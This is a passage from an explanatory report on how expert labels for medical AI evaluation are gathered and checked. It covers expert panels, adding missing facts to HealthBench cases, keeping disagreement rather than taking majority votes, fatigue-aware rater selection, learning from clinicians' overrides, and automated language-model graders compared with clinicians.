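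Panels of three experts are a common way to produce an answer key for medical images. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* examines such panels and concludes that how the experts settle disagreements matters. It names vocal leaders and confirmation bias as known risks. A tired panel member may be especially willing to go along with a confident colleague, and the developer would record the result as consensus.

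Written discussions can also help train raters. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists saw which of their labels were wrong, and they understood the right diagnosis better when they could also read the experts' discussion of the case. A developer could show new raters past disputes in the same way, so the effort put into each discussion would also benefit later work.

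### Supplying missing facts

Since HealthBench physicians disagreed most when a question was vague or left out facts, a developer could add those facts before rating begins. In the cough example, a note might say that the baby has no fever and is feeding well. A physician could write such a note in a minute or two, and it would help every later rater.

No experiment has tested how much adding facts to vague cases would help HealthBench raters, but the data suggest an upper limit. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of cases in the subset that physicians had labelled for uncertainty. If the added facts meant they disagreed on vague cases no more often than on the rest, that rate would fall to about 13%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements.

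The real gain would probably be smaller. Physicians had separately marked whether some questions gave enough context. They disagreed on 35.3% of cases with too little context and still disagreed on 25.8% of cases with enough.

Adding facts can also spoil the test. Real parents leave out the fever, and a good chatbot should ask about it. If the developer adds the missing fact to the question, raters can no longer judge whether the chatbot would have asked. Giving the fact only to the raters avoids this, but they may then mark down a chatbot for not knowing something it wasn't told. Raters could instead write down what they assumed about the patient, so that the developer can separate different assumptions from different medical opinions.

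### Keeping every expert's label

The remedies described so far produce a single label. Some researchers instead keep all the labels and train on the spread of opinion. If two of three physicians prefer the shorter cough answer, a majority vote records a win for that answer, just as a unanimous vote would. A label that keeps the spread records a 67% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69 in the reward model. A developer can also train a separate model on each expert's labels and combine the models' predictions. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of eye photographs in which this worked better than training one model on majority labels, as measured against labels that experts had settled by discussion.

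Keeping each rater's label takes no extra expert time if several people already rate each item. But with only two raters, as in most HealthBench cases, the share who chose "pass" can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A useful estimate of how much raters' judgments vary would need many more raters per case.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object that keeping every label also keeps errors and lapses of attention. Suppose three physicians all think the same answer is better, but each mislabels one pair in ten by accident. They will split two to one on 27% of pairs, and training on all three labels will treat those splits as real differences of opinion. A majority vote would leave only about 3% of pairs with the wrong label, but it would also discard the dissenting label when one physician really holds a different view.

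Kraus and Kroll therefore recommend resolving disagreement when the answer is visible on the page, such as how often a name appears, and preserving it when the answer depends on people's beliefs and experience. On this view, whether a response mentions laboured breathing should have one label, while whether it is kind enough can have several. They expect some reasonable disagreement on questions in between, which probably include most judgments of medical quality.

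They also warn against writing ever stricter rules to eliminate disagreement. In a project they describe, researchers defined television violence so tightly that raters agreed well, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Repeating some items without telling raters would make it safer to keep minority labels. A dissenting physician who gives the same label and a similar reason a month later probably means it, while one who reverses the label may have made a mistake the first time.

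### Choosing cases and raters

If experts' time is scarce, a developer can reserve it for cases where a second judgment is most likely to change the label. RE-WORK's *Direct uncertainty prediction for medical second opinions* describes this problem in medicine, where usually only one expert sees each case and the task is to identify patients on whom experts would disagree.

In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, a model predicted moderately well where experts would disagree about diabetic eye disease in eye photographs, with an area under the curve of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Borgohain and Mariathas's own best model for HealthBench reached only 0.58, using simple features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance.

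Whether the method is worthwhile depends largely on that difference. Suppose experts would disagree on 22.5% of cases and the developer can afford a second reading of 20% of them. Choosing those cases at random would find 20% of the disagreements. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a model with a score of 0.58 would find about 26%, and one with a score of 0.78 about 47%.

Language models also miss errors when they screen text before an expert sees it. For *MeditronFO*, a clinician audited 60 items from an early version of a medical training set and rejected ten. Two language models that checked the data found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. The sample is tiny, but it shows the danger of sending experts only the items that a model flags. This could also make the work more tiring, since experts would see only hard cases instead of a mixture of easy and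 hard ones.

#### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A developer could also take fatigue into account when choosing a rater. The master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) proposes software that ranks the available raters for each item by their past accuracy, current mood and fatigue. Mortágua tested it only on simulated raters, in three groups of 30, which labelled standard datasets such as handwritten digits, wine quality and breast cancer measurements.

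The simulated raters became tired after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods, and more tired with every 20 after that. Each step reduced their accuracy by 2 points in one version and 4 in the other. Mortágua found no measurements to base these figures on, so chose plausible values. Compared with choosing raters by past accuracy alone, the full method produced 37% more correct labels in the first version and 42% more in the second. The models trained on those labels were only 2.5% and 3.7% more accurate.

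Even the gain in correct labels is weak evidence about real raters, because the software used the same fatigue rule that Mortágua built into the simulation. The comparison method was also easy to beat, because it had no rule for sparing a highly accurate rater. A rater who gave all 408 labels in two periods would have lost 36 points of accuracy in the milder version. If the 30 raters had shared the work equally, each would have given about 14 labels in that time and nobody would have become tired.

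Capping the number of labels each person gives would therefore be a fairer comparison, and it needs no information about mood. Mortágua suggests that real systems could use self-reports or bodily signals such as heart rate and pupil size. Raters who fear losing work might not report their tiredness honestly.

### Learning from doctors' decisions at work

Another way to spare experts long rating sessions is to learn from decisions they already make. Many clinics use software that recommends treatments, and when a clinician overrides a recommendation, the override records a preference for something else. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training clinical AI on these records. They developed the idea at the company Altitude while working on a system used in clinics.

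This approach is attractive because the clinician is responsible for an actual patient, the developer pays for no extra hours, and the patient's later health can show whether the decision was sound. However, Singh and colleagues have not yet published tests of the method and say they will report their validation separately.

In one example of the difficulty of combining judgments, three clinicians receive the same correct recommendation to start a heart failure drug. The first checks the patient's blood results and accepts it. The second has never started anyone on the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts the recommendation without much thought, as she does 95% of the time. The count is two votes in favour and one against, but only the first clinician has judged the advice.

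Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause, and each cause calls for a different response:

| Reason for the override | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that isn't in the record | Add that kind of information to the record |
| The clinician disagrees on medical grounds | Use the override to train the reward model |
| The clinician has no time or staff to act on the advice | Leave the override out of the preference data |
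| A clinic rule requires something else | Teach the system the rule |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | Update the estimate of the clinician's skill and offer support |

Their reward model also gives more weight to clinicians who are more skilled in the relevant area. It multiplies the gap in value between two actions by a factor β, which is larger for more skilled clinicians, before converting the result into a probability. Without this weighting, a system might stop recommending a good drug because most clinicians in the group have never prescribed it.

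#### How workload can distort overrides

The weight β plays the same role as 1/λ in the theory of rational inattention, where λ rises with fatigue. But Singh and colleagues tie β to skill, which changes slowly with experience. A skilled clinician who dismisses advice unread at the end of a long clinic would therefore get the same weight as an equally skilled one who studied it in the morning.

That could happen often. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They also cite research linking alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings, to workload and repeated exposure. They roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. In a 40-hour week, that is one every four to six minutes, on top of seeing patients.

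Suppose careful clinicians would accept a good recommendation 85% of the time, but busy ones dismiss 40% of recommendations unread and judge the rest carefully. The acceptance rate falls to 51%, and a model that treats every decision as a careful judgment would rate the advice as barely better than the alternative. If busy clinicians instead accept 40% unread, a bad recommendation that careful clinicians would accept 15% of the time is accepted 49% of the time. The direction of the model's error may depend on whether accepting or dismissing takes less effort.

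The proposal would filter out overrides caused by lack of time, but clinicians don't state their reasons, so the software has to infer them from patterns. Singh and colleagues suggest watching for clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation and checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. Outcomes are hard to interpret, since a patient who goes to hospital after an override might have gone anyway. And if the system wrongly stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the data that might correct the error never appear.

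For similar patients, developers could at least compare decisions made early and late in the day, or when the queue is short and when it is long. If overrides become more common as the queue grows while patients' needs stay the same, some of them reflect workload rather than medical judgment.

### Automated graders checked against clinicians

The most common substitute for a rating session is an automated grader. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three language models to score medical answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and checked its scores against clinicians' ratings. The table shows intraclass correlations with the clinicians for the jury and for two simpler programs that compare an answer with a reference text, as well as the correlation among the clinicians themselves.

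| Compared with clinicians' ratings | Clinical notes | Patients' questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of language models | 0.305 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Overlap in wording with a reference text | 0.445 | 0.343 | 0.361 |
| Similarity in meaning to a reference text | 0.250 | 0.668 | 0.441 |
| Other clinicians | 0.458 | 0.520 | 0.426 |

The claim that the jury matches clinicians rests on the combined result, 0.47 against 0.43. The check involved only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with one another. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports that 20 clinicians took part and that the check covered only two of its benchmarks.

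The program that measures similarity in meaning also scored slightly above the clinicians overall, at 0.44, although it cannot detect whether a difference from the reference text would harm a patient. Exceeding the clinicians' agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence of good clinical judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the jury's small advantage comes from being more consistent than individual clinicians, not from better judgment.

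#### Why matching experts is not enough

A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another just by giving the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists think a certain kind of chatbot answer is safe and 40% think it is dangerous. Two psychiatrists picked at random will agree 52% of the time, while a grader that always says "safe" will agree with a random psychiatrist 60% of the time. The grader's agreement rate is higher whether or not the answer is safe. Careless labels from tired experts also make the grader look better than it is.

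The *MeditronFO* check on HealthBench is much larger than MedHELM's, and its grader's lead over the physicians (0.698 against 0.672) is too big to be sampling error. But OpenAI's own grader, GPT-4.1, also agrees with physicians about as well as they do with one another, scoring 0.709 on the same kind of measure. The two graders still gave clearly different scores to the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

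| Grader | All of HealthBench | Hard questions | Broad criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

GPT-4.1 graded a separate set of the model's answers, but *MeditronFO* argues that the gap comes from the graders rather than the answers. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on 34 broad criteria and more lenient on those written for each conversation. The comparison with physicians covered only the broad criteria, so it could not reveal Gemma's leniency on the others. A developer who switched graders could mistake a 12-point change on the hard questions for progress.

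Checks on raters are more reliable when the reference answers are more accurate. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared a jury of ten language models with the majority vote of seven physicians on whether summaries contained particular facts. The jury reached a kappa of 0.81 on one system's summaries, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. If seven physicians are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 97% of the time, which makes the standard much harder to meet by chance or carelessness. A seven-physician vote takes seven times as many expert hours as a single label, and it can't expose a mistake that most of the seven share.

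Checks on easier cases can hide a grader's weaknesses. *MeditronFO* also tested a judge that compares two answers to a medical question, using 576 pairs where every clinician had preferred the same answer or called a tie. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.58 overall but only 0.31 on which answer was safer, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with one another. A developer could test whether the judge or the clinicians miss dangerous advice by deleting a vital warning from some good answers and recording who notices.
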